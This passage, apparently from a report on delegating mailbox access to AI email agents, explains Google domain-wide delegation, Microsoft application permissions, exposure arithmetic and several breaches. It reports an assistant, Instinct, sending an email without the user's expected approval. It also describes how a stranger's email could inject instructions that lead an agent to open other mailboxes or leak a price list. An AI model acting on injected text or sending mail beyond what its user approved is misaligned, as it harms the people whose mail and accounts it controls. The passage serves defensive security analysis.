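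Delayed sending reverses the default, so the agent's message goes out after, say, ten minutes unless the manager cancels it. Yan proposes such a countdown for reversible actions, and an email is reversible until the countdown ends. The delay suits a manager at her desk who glances at a list of outgoing replies. At three in the morning, when nobody is there to cancel, it only makes sending slower, so an office that closes at six would need a rule that holds overnight mail until somebody is in.

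### When review pays for itself

Whether the review is worth its cost comes down to a short calculation. For each message, reviewing saves the chance that the message is bad, times the share of bad messages the reviewer catches, times the cost of a bad message. It costs the minutes spent, times the value of a minute. Review pays when

p × c × L > t × w

where p is the error rate, c the share caught, L the cost of a bad message, t the minutes per review and w the value of the reviewer's minute.

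Suppose the agent writes 40 messages a day and 2% of them are bad. The manager catches 60% of the bad ones, close to Yan's result, and spends half a minute reviewing each message, within the range Hossain and colleagues measured. Her time is worth $1 a minute, and a bad message costs the company $100 on average. The error rate and both dollar figures are assumptions. Review then costs $20 a day and prevents $48 of losses.

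| Change to the example | Daily cost of review | Daily loss prevented | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $48 | Yes |
| She catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | $20 | $11 | No |
| Only 0.5% of messages are bad | $20 | $12 | No |
| Each review takes two minutes | $80 | $48 | No |
| A bad message costs $25 | $20 | $12 | No |
| A bad message costs $1,000 | $20 | $480 | Yes |
| The agent writes 200 messages a day | $100 | $240 | Yes |
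| It writes 200, and she tires and catches 20% | $100 | $80 | No |

The number of messages doesn't appear in the formula because it increases the effort of reviewing and the benefit in the same proportion. It matters only if the volume tires her. With the other assumptions fixed, she has to catch at least 25% of the bad messages for the review to break even. If each draft took two minutes to review, even a perfect reviewer would only break even.

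Whether review is worthwhile depends on several inputs, but the cost of a bad message varies far more than the others. A wrong acknowledgement might cost $5. At the 2% error rate, reviewing it saves six cents on average and uses 50 cents of the manager's time, so the opponents are right about routine mail. A wrong price might cost $2,000. Reviewing that reply saves $24 on the same assumptions, and still saves $2 if she catches only 5% of errors, as the testers did late in their sessions. Poor detection rates alone therefore can't defeat the case for draft-only, because even a tired reviewer is worth having when mistakes are expensive enough.

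The calculation leaves out good drafts that the reviewer rejects. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about 8% of legitimate requests when they saw a plain prompt and about 14% when they saw the most informative display. If the manager needlessly rewrites four good drafts a day at three minutes each, she loses another $12, which reduces the daily gain in the original example from $28 to $16. Customers' waiting time would reduce the gain further.

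Nobody knows a new agent's error rate on a particular manager's mail, which is perhaps the best reason to start with drafts. If she reviews everything for a month and records her corrections, she will have about 800 drafts to judge from. She can then let the agent send, without review, the kinds of message she never had to correct.

She can't learn about rare disasters from that record. Suppose that one in 1,000 bad messages costs $100,000, perhaps because it discloses a confidential offer. Those disasters alone would account for the whole $100 average in the example. The agent writes 10,000 messages a year (40 a day over 250 working days), of which 200 are bad, so she should expect such a disaster about once in five years. She could let it send everything unread for four years, see no disaster, and reasonably conclude that reviewing had been a waste of time.

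## Domain-wide delegation and the scale of exposure

So far the sales manager's agent has had access only to her own mailbox. Suppose her company employs 2,000 people and now wants the agent to answer customers for all 12 of its salespeople. Each salesperson could approve the agent on a consent screen, as she did, or an administrator could approve it once for the whole company. The administrator's approval would save each salesperson a minute, but it could also give the agent authority over the mailboxes of 1,988 people who will never use it.

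### How Google's grant works

Google calls this company-wide approval domain-wide delegation in Google Workspace, its package of mail, calendar and documents for organisations. The approval usually goes to a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person.

1. A super administrator, the highest rank of administrator in Workspace, enters the service account's client ID in the Admin console, along with the scopes it may use. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation*, an undated help page, explains that the program can then use employees' data "without requiring their consent".
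2. When the agent needs a mailbox, its program writes a short request that names the service account, the scopes and one user. It signs the request with the service account's private key.
3. Google's authorisation server checks the signature and the grant, and returns a short-lived access token for that user.
4. The program attaches the token to its calls to Gmail, which carries them out as that user.

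The request in step 2 might look like this before signing:

```
{
  "iss": "sales-agent@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com",
  "sub": "manager@example.com",
  "scope": "https://www.googleapis.com/auth/gmail.send",
  "aud": "https://oauth2.googleapis.com/token",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200
}
```

To send mail as the finance director, the program would change the "sub" line and sign again. Google would check the new request against the same grant, and nobody else would have to approve it.

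Despite its name, domain-wide delegation works by impersonation, because the request has no "act" claim to separate the agent from the manager. However, Khen, a researcher at the security company Hunters, found in 2023 that Google's log records both identities, with the user's address as the actor and the service account's identity in a separate parameter. An investigator who read only the actor field would blame the manager for what the agent did.

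Under domain-wide delegation, whoever configures a program, rather than the employee, chooses whether it may use the employee's mailbox. When someone selects a service account for a Gmail step in Sim, a tool for building agent workflows, Sim shows a field labelled "Impersonated Account". If they enter a colleague's email address there, the workflow sends mail from the colleague's account.

If an agent's program let the language model fill in that address, a stranger's email might lead the model to request the finance director's mailbox. The program should instead take the address from the session of the employee using the agent, and refuse any address that is not one of the 12. This check would not stop a thief who has copied the private key and can sign requests elsewhere.

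### Which users the grant reaches

The scopes limit what the service account can do in a mailbox, but not whose mailbox it can open. As of September 2026, Google Cloud's guide stated that scopes "don't restrict which users the service account can impersonate". Those users include super administrators. The form in the Admin console has fields for a client ID and scopes, but none for a user or department.

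Programs that a company installs from the Google Workspace Marketplace, Google's store for add-on software, seem to be an exception. According to Google's *Install Marketplace apps for your organization*, an administrator can limit a program's installation to certain groups or organizational units (the branches into which a company sorts its accounts). Google doesn't specify there whether this limit also applies to the program's service account.

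Two vendors indicate that organizational units can limit what a program with domain-wide delegation can access. Cronofy, a calendar software company, tells customers in *Restricting Service Account Access* that its program still uses domain-wide delegation but "will be sandboxed within the Organizational Unit". AODocs' *Grant data access on your Google domain* shows its program with no access to a unit called "Finance". Both vendors are describing their own products, so a company that relies on the limit should test it by having the program request a mailbox outside the permitted unit.

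An administrator who installs a program through the Marketplace can revoke all of its access but not individual scopes, according to Google's *Manage data access for admin-installed Marketplace apps*. If she instead enters the grant manually in the Admin console, she can remove a single scope but can't exclude a department, such as finance, from the grant.

Google added other controls for agents during 2026. In May, *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) introduced a control centre that gathers AI settings in one place, but the announcement lists no limit on which users a delegated service account may impersonate. In November, *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced further administrator policies. Anyone setting up a grant in December should check those policies for a per-user limit before accepting that the agent must reach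 all 2,000 mailboxes.

### Calculating exposure

A credential's exposure is the set of accounts and operations it can reach if somebody misuses it. If it permits the same operations in every account, the size of that set is

exposure = users reachable × operations permitted

The sales agent needs two operations, reading and sending, in 12 mailboxes, which makes 24.

| Credential | Mailboxes reachable | Operations | Exposure | Compared with the need |
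|---|---|---|---|---|
| One salesperson's token | 1 | 2 | 2 | One twelfth |
| A store of 12 tokens | 12 | 2 | 24 | Equal |
| Domain-wide delegation, read and send | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 | About 167 times |
| Domain-wide delegation, read only | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | About 83 times |

Removing the sending scope halves the exposure of the domain-wide grant. This is worth doing if the agent doesn't need to send mail, but the grant still covers 1,988 mailboxes that the agent has no use for.

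The numbers are crude because they count every mailbox and every operation equally. The finance director's mailbox alone might be worth more to a thief than those of all 12 salespeople. Exposure also doesn't account for the likelihood of misuse. If all mailboxes were equally valuable, the domain-wide credential would have to be 167 times less likely than the token store to be compromised for the expected losses to be equal. A careful company might guard one credential much better than a young vendor guards its database, but it would struggle to make a compromise 167 times less likely.

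Individual consent may be less safe than it looks, because a thief may not have to steal tokens one at a time. An agent that works overnight needs a refresh token for each user, and its maker may well keep them all in one database. Someone who broke into that database could get all 12 mailboxes at once, along with those of the maker's other customers, as in the Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025.

The advantage also shrinks as more employees sign up. With 200 users, the domain-wide grant reaches 10 times as many mailboxes as the token store, and with 2,000 it reaches the same number. In *Google Domain-Wide Delegation, Explained*, de Mello argues for individual consent because it limits the damage from a breach and leaves no administrator-level key to guard. He works for Nylas, which sells that model. His argument is sound for the 12 salespeople, but a store with tokens for all 2,000 employees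 would need guarding as carefully as an administrator's key. Individual consent would still keep the mailbox of anyone who declined to connect it out of the store.

### Scopes that create further access

Some permissions let a program give others access, so counting the mailboxes and operations they cover understates the risk. Gmail's gmail.settings.sharing scope covers sensitive settings, including who may manage an employee's mail. Google makes it available only to service accounts with domain-wide delegation.

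A program whose grant includes this scope could add delegates to any mailbox in the company. If somebody misused the grant this way, deleting it would stop further changes but might leave the new delegates in place, so the company would have to check 2,000 mailboxes for them. An agent that answers customers doesn't need this scope.

### Application permissions in Microsoft 365

Microsoft's counterpart to domain-wide delegation is the application permission, which lets a program work without a signed-in user. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission*, a program with Mail.Send as an application permission can send from any mailbox in the organisation, including the chief executive's. A program with Mail.Read as an application permission can likewise read every mailbox.

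In Microsoft's system, the program signs in with its own secret or certificate, receives a token that is not tied to a user, and specifies a mailbox in each call. A stolen Microsoft access token is more dangerous than a Google one because it gives access to every mailbox the program may use, whereas the Google token gives access to one person's mailbox until it expires. In either system, a thief who has the program's long-lived key can access everyone's mailbox.

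Exchange Online can limit a program to chosen mailboxes through Role Based Access Control (RBAC) for Applications, a feature Microsoft launched in December 2022. An administrator would set this up for the sales agent as follows.

1. She registers the agent's program in Entra but does not consent to Mail.Send there.
2. She creates a record in Exchange that points to the program's identity in Entra.
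3. She defines a management scope, which is a filter that selects mailboxes and has nothing to do with the scopes on a token. She runs the filter first to check that it returns only the 12 salespeople.
4. She assigns the program the role "Application Mail.Send" within that management scope.

The agent can now send from 12 mailboxes, although none of the 12 salespeople has seen a consent screen. If she assigns the reading role the same way, the agent's exposure is 24, the same as with the store of tokens. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, the feature also works for programs registered in another organisation, so she could apply it to a vendor's agent.

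The filter can select mailboxes by group membership or by other properties. Microsoft counts only direct members of a group, so the agent wouldn't work for a salesperson in a subgroup. This is annoying but safe, because the agent gets too little access rather than too much. A filter that selects everyone whose department is "Sales" can be unsafe, because anyone who can edit the department field can give the agent access to more mailboxes.

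Office 365 for IT Pros reports that many scripts still use Mail.Send without restriction more than three years after the launch. It suggests that developers either don't know about the alternative or choose the quicker option when a deadline is close. It gives no count, but the explanation is plausible because consenting to the broad permission in Entra takes one step instead of four.

### The union rule

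An administrator can follow all four steps correctly and still restrict nothing. Exchange adds the permissions it grants to those from Entra, so for any one operation

mailboxes reachable = mailboxes granted in Entra ∪ mailboxes granted in Exchange

Suppose the company tried the agent last year and gave it unrestricted Mail.Read permission in Entra. The administrator now assigns it a role for reading the 12 salespeople's mailboxes. The agent can still read all 2,000 mailboxes because the old permission still applies. Microsoft gives this case as an example and warns that the result is "no effective resource scoping". The new role limits the agent only after she removes the old consent from Entra.

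She could easily miss this because the command for testing the setup doesn't check permissions granted in Entra. If she tests the finance director's mailbox, the command correctly reports that the new role doesn't cover it, but the agent can still read it under the old consent.

The same rule makes the order of steps important for companies moving off Application Access Policies, Microsoft's older mechanism, which restricts only the permissions granted in Entra. Microsoft tells them to remove the Entra consent first and then the old policy. If they removed the policy first, the program could reach every mailbox until the consent was removed too. Microsoft also describes a program whose old policy allows only mailbox A while its new role allows every mailbox except A. The program can therefore reach every mailbox, even though each limit looks meaningful separately.

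The rule applies to each operation separately, so a company can give each one a different reach. Microsoft expects some programs to have Mail.Read for the whole organisation and Mail.Send for a few mailboxes. In the example, the exposure is then the sum over the two operations, 2,000 + 12 = 2,012, compared with 4,000 if both were unrestricted. This might suit a program that searches all the company's mail and reports its findings from one address. A sales agent should have both operations limited to the 12 mailboxes.

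### Midnight Blizzard

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state-sponsored group it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into its corporate email. By Microsoft's account, the group began in late November 2023 by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication. It then took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to give the group's own programs an Exchange role with full access to mailboxes. The group took email from senior leaders and from security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January.

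The breach shows what an attacker can do with a broadly privileged program that nobody is watching, although no AI agent was involved. Microsoft said the group had accessed only a very small percentage of its corporate accounts. The exposure was much larger, because the group had obtained a role that allowed full access to mailboxes in general and chose which ones to open.

The test application's most dangerous permission was the power to grant other programs access. An administrator who counted only the mailboxes the application could open itself might have thought it fairly harmless. RBAC for Applications, which can limit a program to a few mailboxes, existed by then, but that limit doesn't help much if an attacker can create a second program and give it an unrestricted role. Organizations also have to let only a few people and programs make such grants.

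### DeleFriend

Google's system has a related problem, which Hunters publicised in 2023 under the name DeleFriend. When a super administrator approves a service account, the grant attaches to the account's identifier, not to a particular key. Anyone who can create a new key for that account can therefore use the existing grant. Khen points out that the common Editor role on a Google Cloud project includes the right to create keys. A developer with that role could read any mailbox the grant covers, even without administrative rights in Workspace.

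*Exploring a Critical Risk in Google Workspace's Domain-Wide Delegation Feature*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reports the same weakness and describes a mismatch between the modest permission an insider needs and the damage they could do with it. Unit 42 first reported the problem to Google in June 2023, and the Workspace team answered on 2 August that it would implement a fix if required. Hunters submitted its own report five days later. Google initially classed that report as an "Abuse Risk" and accepted it on 31 October, but had not changed the design when Hunters published. Google replied publicly that the report identified no underlying security flaw in its products, and it advised customers to give every account as little privilege as possible.

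Google's position is defensible. Companies should replace keys periodically, and if the grant belonged to a key, a super administrator would have to approve each replacement. Exploiting the weakness also requires access to an account in the target company's Google Cloud, a detection engineer at the security company Critical Start told Infosecurity Magazine.

Google lets only super administrators create these grants because the grants are so powerful, so it is odd that a much less trusted employee can then use one. Khen proposed an optional setting that would tie a grant to a specific key. Companies that replace keys often could leave it off. His team had found that most organisations keep one key for the whole life of a program, so the setting would have inconvenienced them little.

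Without such a setting, a company that wants to know who can read its mail has to check two lists. The Admin console shows which service accounts have a grant, and Google Cloud shows who can create keys or sign requests for those accounts. Different teams often manage the two, and both may be unaware that the Google Cloud list affects who can read email.

### Why companies use these grants

Some programs need access to every mailbox. If a regulator requires a company to archive all its email, individual consent would let employees keep their messages out of the archive. Arctera's *Domain-Wide Authority Delegation to the Service Account* (2026) is a setup page for a data-capture product that requires domain-wide delegation. A company moving 2,000 mailboxes to a new provider over a weekend also can't wait for 2,000 people to click "Allow". In both cases the program needs access to every user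 it can reach, so the grant isn't excessive, provided that its scopes are narrow and the company removes it when the work is done.

Google also suggests the grant for internal programs that add events to employees' calendars, and for ordinary OAuth programs that a company wants its employees to use without a consent screen. Showing people fewer consent screens has some security value, since someone who accepts them every week may eventually accept a malicious one. A central grant is also easier to revoke than 12 separate consents, which may take time to find. Google says programs that depend on the grant stop working immediately when an administrator deletes it.

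These are good reasons for central approval, but they don't require giving the agent access to everyone's mailbox. Microsoft's restricted role lets an administrator approve the sales agent centrally for just 12 mailboxes. With Google, installing the agent from the Marketplace for one organizational unit may do the same, if the vendor offers that option and testing confirms the limit. If neither option is available, asking 12 users to consent individually is worth it to keep the agent out of the other 1,988 mailboxes.

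An assistant for all 2,000 employees is a harder case because it will eventually need every mailbox, though at any moment it needs only the mailbox of the person using it. The company could have a small separate program sign requests instead of the agent. This program would check who is using the agent and pass it a token for that user alone. If a stranger's email hijacked the agent, the attacker could then reach only that user's mailbox, and would have to take over the small program to reach the rest. Google Cloud recommends a similar division, with a "token broker", for applications whose parts need different permissions.

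### Safeguards for administrators

Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* first advises companies to avoid domain-wide delegation unless a critical business need requires a program to bypass users' consent. If a company does need it, the scopes should be as narrow as the task allows. An archive, for example, needs to read mail but not send it, so gmail.readonly is enough.

A service account key is a small file that works from any computer, and Khen notes that it has no expiry date by default. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* advises companies to avoid such keys whenever possible. Domain-wide delegation works without them, because a program can ask Google to sign each request through an interface called signJwt. Google then keeps the private key, so there is no file to copy. This protects against theft of the key, but a hijacked agent that has permission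 to use signJwt can still ask for signatures.

A company can also forbid the creation of new keys, which closes the route that DeleFriend describes. But existing keys still work after the ban, as an example in *From a Leaked Pipeline Credential to Bulk Data* (Stevens, 2026) shows. The administrator therefore has to find and delete the old keys, and also check who has the Service Account Token Creator role, because its holders can act as the service account without a key.

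Since August 2024, Workspace has offered a setting that prevents a super administrator from creating a domain-wide grant until another super administrator approves it. This helps if somebody steals the first one's password. According to Google's *Expanding multi-party-approvals to domain-wide-delegation actions* (2024), the setting is off by default and available only to companies with at least two super administrators. It would not stop the misuse that Hunters described, because making a new key for an approved account doesn't change the grant.

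Deleting a grant also requires the second approval, so a super administrator who needs to cut off the agent in an emergency may have to reach a colleague first. She should know beforehand how to disable the service account in Google Cloud, which doesn't change the grant in Workspace.

Google also recommends keeping these service accounts in a dedicated cloud project with as few editors as possible. A company can do this only for accounts it owns. If a vendor's service account holds the grant, the vendor decides who can create its keys and how to store them. The customer controls the scopes and can delete the grant, but otherwise depends on the vendor's security, much as it would if the vendor held a store of tokens.

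Finally, someone has to review the grants regularly. Google suggests removing unused scopes and deleting clients the company no longer needs, such as a migration tool after the migration. The reviewer may find it hard to tell what a grant is for. Khen reports that when an administrator approves a service account, the Workspace log identifies it only by a 21-digit number, so the reviewer may have to search Google Cloud's records to learn its name. His team lists every delegated account with the date of its last call. An account that last made a call two years ago is probably safe to remove, but it can still open all 2,000 mailboxes until someone removes it.

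## How delegated credentials fail

The sales manager is safe only if the agent uses its permission for her purposes, nobody else gets the token, and the tools in between pass on her messages unchanged. Access to her mailbox should also not open her other accounts, and the permission should end when she no longer needs it. Each of these conditions has failed in practice, and a control that protects one often does not protect the others.

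### A valid credential used for the wrong purpose

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), written about eleven years after it happened.

Any Tymshare customer could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in a system directory called SYSX. To let the compiler write that file, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX, which also contained the company's billing records.

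A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write his debugging output there. He had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the billing information was lost.

Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse all output to SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare's rules for opening a file grew to include 14 "and"s and "or"s.

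In Hardy's view, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that had given it access to SYSX, but had no way to specify which source's authority to use for a particular file.

An agent that reads a stranger's email is in the same position as the compiler. The mail service checks that the agent may send from the manager's mailbox, just as the operating system checked that the compiler could write in SYSX, but neither checks who wanted the action. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission for SYSX. Adding a permission can make an agent unsafe in the same way. A stranger can mislead an assistant that only summarises the manager's mail into writing a bad summary. If the manager later gives it permission to send, the same stranger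 may be able to make it send her price list, even though its code has not changed.

The comparison is weaker for the deputies themselves, the compiler and the agent. The compiler was designed to accept a file name, was given one, and would have done the same thing every time. The agent fails only if its language model treats part of a message as an instruction, which may happen on one run and not on another. The customer was also entitled to tell the compiler where to put his output, whereas the stranger is not entitled to give the agent any instructions.

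This difference affects the repair. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and try to open a file on the customer's authority alone. A request for the billing file would then fail. The programmers could do this because the code wrote statistics and debugging output in separate operations. (Some other programs needed more than two hats.) In an agent, the manager's instruction and the stranger's text go into the same model, and one tool call comes out. The agent's program could ask the model whose wishes it was following, but a stranger who had misled the model about the task could mislead it about that too.

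Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, each of which identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he would have had none for the billing file.

For email, the program around the model could hold the token and let the model only reply within one conversation. A stranger who told the agent to forward mail to an outside address would then fail, because the model would have no way to write to that address. But he could still ask the agent to include the price list in its reply to him, so the program would also have to limit what the agent can read while answering him. Even with both limits, the agent could wrongly promise a customer a discount in a reply it was supposed to send. Hardy's remedy would not prevent this, because it controls which objects a program can use and not the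 text it writes.

### Tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift

Someone who steals an agent's token can use the agent's access without having to mislead the agent. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts where other companies kept customer records.

According to Salesloft's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attack began several months earlier. Between March and June, the attackers had access to the company's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, where they downloaded files, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft kept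 deployment secrets in GitHub, so the security of the AWS environment depended on that of GitHub. It adds that most customers probably saw Drift only as an approved Salesforce app and did not realise that their data now also depended on Salesloft's cloud.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts, reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. They exported large volumes of data, including support cases and user records, and searched it for passwords, AWS keys and other credentials. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known use, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

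Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. The true figure probably lies between the two, since some stolen tokens may not have been used and some companies that lost data may not have announced it.

The attackers also had tokens for Drift Email, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in what Google called a very small number of Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the attackers could have opened only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company. If Drift had held domain-wide grants, the same theft could have exposed every mailbox at those companies.

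Shorter-lived access tokens would not have helped much, because the attackers had also stolen refresh tokens. Restricting where the tokens worked might have helped. Of the 20 network addresses that Google published for the attackers, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that conceals where a request comes from. Requests from those addresses would have failed if Drift's customers had accepted its tokens only from Drift's own servers. The attackers could perhaps have sent the requests from inside Drift's AWS environment instead, but they would have had to stay there for the whole theft and risk discovery.

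Customers could also have connected fewer systems to Drift. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never linked it directly to Salesforce, so the attackers could not steal a Salesforce token belonging to Sophos. Salesloft has since replaced Drift's tokens and other secrets, improved its logging and reduced privileges to the minimum each function needs. These measures are sensible, but customers have little way to check how well a vendor keeps to them.

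### Context.ai and Vercel

A similar theft took place in 2026 at Context.ai, an AI vendor. Its office suite, released in June 2025, included agents that could act in a user's other applications. In its 19 April statement, *Security Update*, Context.ai (2026) reports that an intruder entered its AWS environment in March and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware on a Context.ai employee's computer around February.

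One of the tokens belonged to an employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer, so a review of its suppliers would probably have missed the connection.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the stolen access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and then their Vercel account. From there the attacker got into Vercel's internal systems and read settings that customers had not marked as sensitive, which can include API keys and database passwords. Vercel first found a limited subset of affected customers and later a small number more. It also said the compromise of the AI tool might have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

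Context.ai had noticed the intrusion in March. It hired investigators, informed one customer and shut down the AWS environment, but it learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from Vercel. Shutting down the environment did not cancel the tokens, because a copied token works at Google until it expires or somebody revokes it. A vendor that discovers an intruder near its token store should therefore revoke every token without waiting to find out whether the intruder took any, even though each user then has to reconnect. Revoking the tokens in March might still have been too late for Vercel, since Trend Micro dates the first use of the employee's token to that month as well.

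Vercel could also have restricted this grant itself, because Google Workspace lets administrators decide which outside programs employees may connect to their work accounts. Context.ai says Vercel's settings seem to have allowed it. Context.ai has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but its point is fair, because an administrator would have had a chance to refuse if employees had needed approval for an unfamiliar program that requested full access.

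### A tool that copied outgoing mail

A token that hasn't been stolen can still pass through untrustworthy software. In September 2025, npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, offered a tool server called postmark-mcp. It let agents send email through Postmark, a mail-sending service. In its *Security Alert*, Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and that the package's author was impersonating it. The security company Koi, which reported the package to npm, says the author copied the code from Postmark's public repository.

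For 15 versions, the package worked as its users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every message to the package's author. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports the same version and method.

If the sales manager's agent had used this server to answer a customer, she could have approved the message without noticing anything wrong. She would have seen the right text addressed to the right person, because the agent's tool call would have contained nothing else. The server would then have added its author as a second recipient and sent the message with a valid credential, and Postmark would have delivered the author's copy like any other mail. A firewall that allowed the server to contact only Postmark would not have stopped the copy either.

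Koi, which sells protection against malicious packages, offered a guess that the package was leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, each by a different organisation, and multiplied the resulting 300 organisations by 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, an email security vendor, reports only 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm, so 1,500 can't have been typical for a week. One organisation may also download a package many times. The number of victims was probably well below 300, though nobody seems to have counted them.

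A company already using the package could have avoided the malicious version by staying on an earlier one and comparing each update with the last before installing it. The reviewer would have had to spot one new line. These precautions would not have helped anyone who first installed the package after 17 September, when Paubox says the malicious version appeared. They would have needed to ask Postmark whether the package was genuine.

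The author deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept working. Koi told users to uninstall the package and replace any credentials they had sent by email while it was running.

### Mail access that opens other accounts

Many websites send password-reset links and login codes by email, so anyone who can read the sales manager's mailbox may be able to get into accounts she never connected to the agent. Neither a draft-only limit nor a read-only token prevents this, because permission to read is enough. This is another reason for Google to treat gmail.readonly as more sensitive than gmail.send.

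The exposure calculation for domain-wide grants doesn't count accounts whose passwords can be reset through a mailbox. If 40 other accounts use a manager's mailbox for password resets, a token that reads only that mailbox could give access to as many as 41 accounts, even though the scope's name doesn't indicate access to the other 40.

In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity company Descope, puts email first among the things people should be careful about giving an agent. He says agents are already resetting passwords in ways users did not expect, but he gives no specific case, and his company sells access-control products.

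The Vercel breach is better evidence that access to one account can give access to another. The attacker went directly from the employee's Google Workspace account to their Vercel account. Vercel does not explain whether the attacker used an emailed link or the option to sign in with Google. The difference matters little to the employee, because either way their Vercel account was only as safe as their Google account.

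An agent can also acquire new authority while doing its job properly, for example by registering for a booking service and receiving an account and password. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) argues that permission to obtain something should not automatically include permission to use it. In one of its examples, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on a read-only cloud computer. The payment, order and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential.

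Zhu and Wang propose putting each new credential in a vault that the agent can't open. A separate program would determine what the credential permits, and the agent could use it only after a second authorisation. Their reference implementation accepted all 20 harmless test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Because these were prepared cases, the result shows that the rules work as designed, but not how well they would work in ordinary use.

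The design also assumes that everything the agent acquires passes through the vault, but a reset link goes straight to a mailbox the agent already reads. To protect email in the same way, a company would need a filter that withholds login codes and reset links from the agent, and the filter would miss some. It is safer for the manager to protect her important accounts with an authenticator app or a passkey, so that an emailed link or code is not enough to sign in.

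Instinct, a personal assistant that people use by text message and phone, offers another partial remedy. In September 2026 it began giving its agents their own email addresses, as reported in Cadena 3's *Instinct, el asistente de IA viral, ahora cuenta con su propio correo*. The agent can register for services with its own address, and the user can forward only the messages it needs, such as an order confirmation for something she wants to return. Password reset links for her existing accounts still go to her own mailbox, which the agent can't reach unless she has connected it. But anyone who gains control of the agent's mailbox may be able to take over the accounts the agent has registered.

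Instinct's early users had given it more access than that. In August, SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* summarised a TechCrunch report in which testers complained that deceptive messages could easily fool the assistant. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said it had sent an email for her without showing it to her first. According to Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*, the email was ordinary, but she had expected the assistant to check with her, and she disconnected her mailbox. By mid-September Instinct reportedly had more than 100,000 users, so a handful of complaints is little evidence of how often such things happen. None of these users reported that Instinct had taken over another account.

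### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Another Instinct user, Claire Vo, said she disconnected her Google account at 11 a.m. and received a summary of her email at 2 p.m. When she asked how, the assistant replied that it had kept earlier messages so that it could search them. A stored copy is more likely than a token that still worked, because access tokens typically last less than three hours.

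Revoking a token stops a program from fetching more mail but does not delete what it has already fetched. In a privacy policy updated on 17 November, Instinct says that when a user disconnects Google Workspace, it stops using and keeping the data it obtained directly from Workspace, unless the law requires otherwise. It may keep data already collected from other services until the user separately asks it to delete that data. Users have to trust the company on both points, since neither they nor Google can inspect its servers.

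The revocation itself may also take time.

| Action | When the program loses access |
|---|---|
| Delete a domain-wide grant in Google Workspace | Immediately |
| Remove one scope from a domain-wide grant | Up to 24 hours, usually less |
| Remove an Exchange role from an idle program | After about 30 minutes |
| Remove an Exchange role from an active program | After up to two hours |
| Revoke an OAuth grant where the service checks only the token's signature and expiry | When the access token expires, often after an hour |

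Exchange temporarily stores a program's permissions so that it doesn't have to look them up for every request, which means that removing a permission doesn't take effect immediately. According to Microsoft, the stored copy lasts longer for a busy program, so an agent that is actively sending unwanted messages keeps its access longer than an idle one. At one message every ten seconds, it could send 720 more in the two hours after an administrator removed its role.

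She might also believe she had stopped the agent. Microsoft's test command doesn't use the stored copy, so it would show that the role was gone while the agent was still sending.

An administrator who discovers that an agent is sending mail it shouldn't may want to remove only the sending scope, so that the agent can still read mail. At Google, that edit might not take effect until the next day, so in an emergency she should delete the whole grant and set up a narrower one afterwards.

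These delays are short compared with how long people leave unused grants in place. A grant for a program somebody tried once can remain active for years, because nothing reminds people to remove it after they stop using the program. Zhu and Wang describe a related mistake with purchases, in which a refund returns the money but leaves the credential working. Similarly, the manager might cancel her subscription to an email agent and assume its access had ended too.

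Secureworks, a security company owned by Sophos, benefited from removing grants early. It shut down Drift and all associated integrations in April 2025. The attackers were already in Salesloft's GitHub account by then, but Secureworks had no working Drift connection for them to use when the thefts took place in August.

### What a better model would change

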